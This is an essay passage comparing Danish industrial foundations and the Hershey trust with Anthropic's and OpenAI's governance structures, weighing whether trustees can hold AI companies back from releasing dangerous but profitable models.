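Boards of trustees that choose their own members have long controlled large companies, especially in Denmark. The Carlsberg Foundation, which dates from 1876, controls the brewer. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has a little over a quarter of the drug maker's shares and about three-quarters of the votes. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Steen Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that companies with such owners replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Caspar Rose, 2004) found that listed Danish companies owned by foundations did at least as well as others.

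This is good evidence that control of this kind can last for generations without ruining the business. Some of the difference may come from selection, because founders are more likely to leave a healthy company to a foundation than a failing one. A foundation whose rules forbid it to sell a company will also keep it going when another owner would have merged or closed it. These studies measure profits and survival, not whether foundations restrain dangerous products, so they are more relevant to Anthropic's investors than to people worried about superintelligence.

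Danish foundations also have money at stake. If Novo Nordisk does badly, its foundation has less to give away. Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company, which makes it easier for them to oppose a profitable release but gives them less reason to watch the business closely.

Separation between a foundation and its company seems to matter too. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 Danish companies and found that they performed better when the foundation's board was more detached from the company's management. Anthropic has more of this separation than OpenAI, since its trustees are a separate group, while most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

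Foundations can use their power over the companies they control. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation demanded wider changes to the company's board than the directors would accept, and the chairman and six others left. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, took over as the company's chairman. Unlike OpenAI's employees, who had threatened to follow Altman, Novo Nordisk's did not threaten to follow the departing directors. But the dispute was about commercial performance, so it doesn't show how employees would react if trustees gave up profits for safety.

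Foundations can also relax their rules when a company needs capital. Carlsberg's foundation once had to own more than half of the company's shares, a commitment the founder had intended to be permanent. In 2007 it changed its charter to require only a quarter of the shares, provided it kept a majority of the votes. This let Carlsberg sell new shares to pay for an acquisition while the foundation kept control.

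Unlike Anthropic's trustees, Carlsberg's are elected by an outside body, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, from among its members. This is useful because the people running the foundation can't simply appoint their friends as trustees, though the trustees are still a small elite.

Trustees and the public can disagree, as they did over the American chocolate maker Hershey. A charitable trust that supports a school for poor children controls the company. In 2002 the trustees decided to sell the company because they thought the school's money depended too much on one business. Residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs. The state's attorney general, who was running for governor, won a court order against the sale, and the trustees abandoned it.

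In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) estimated that the planned sale had raised Hershey's share price by more than 25% after adjusting for market movements, and that cancelling it cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. They argued that the attorney general had hurt the children the trust was meant to help. The town's residents would have disagreed. Both the children and the residents could claim to be the public that the trustees ought to serve, but the attorney general had a political reason to favor the residents because they could vote.

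The residents of Hershey had an elected official who could take the trustees to court. Morley and colleagues name two parties that can enforce the terms of Anthropic's trust: the company, and groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough. These parties are also the most likely to gain if the trustees allow the release of a dangerous but profitable model.
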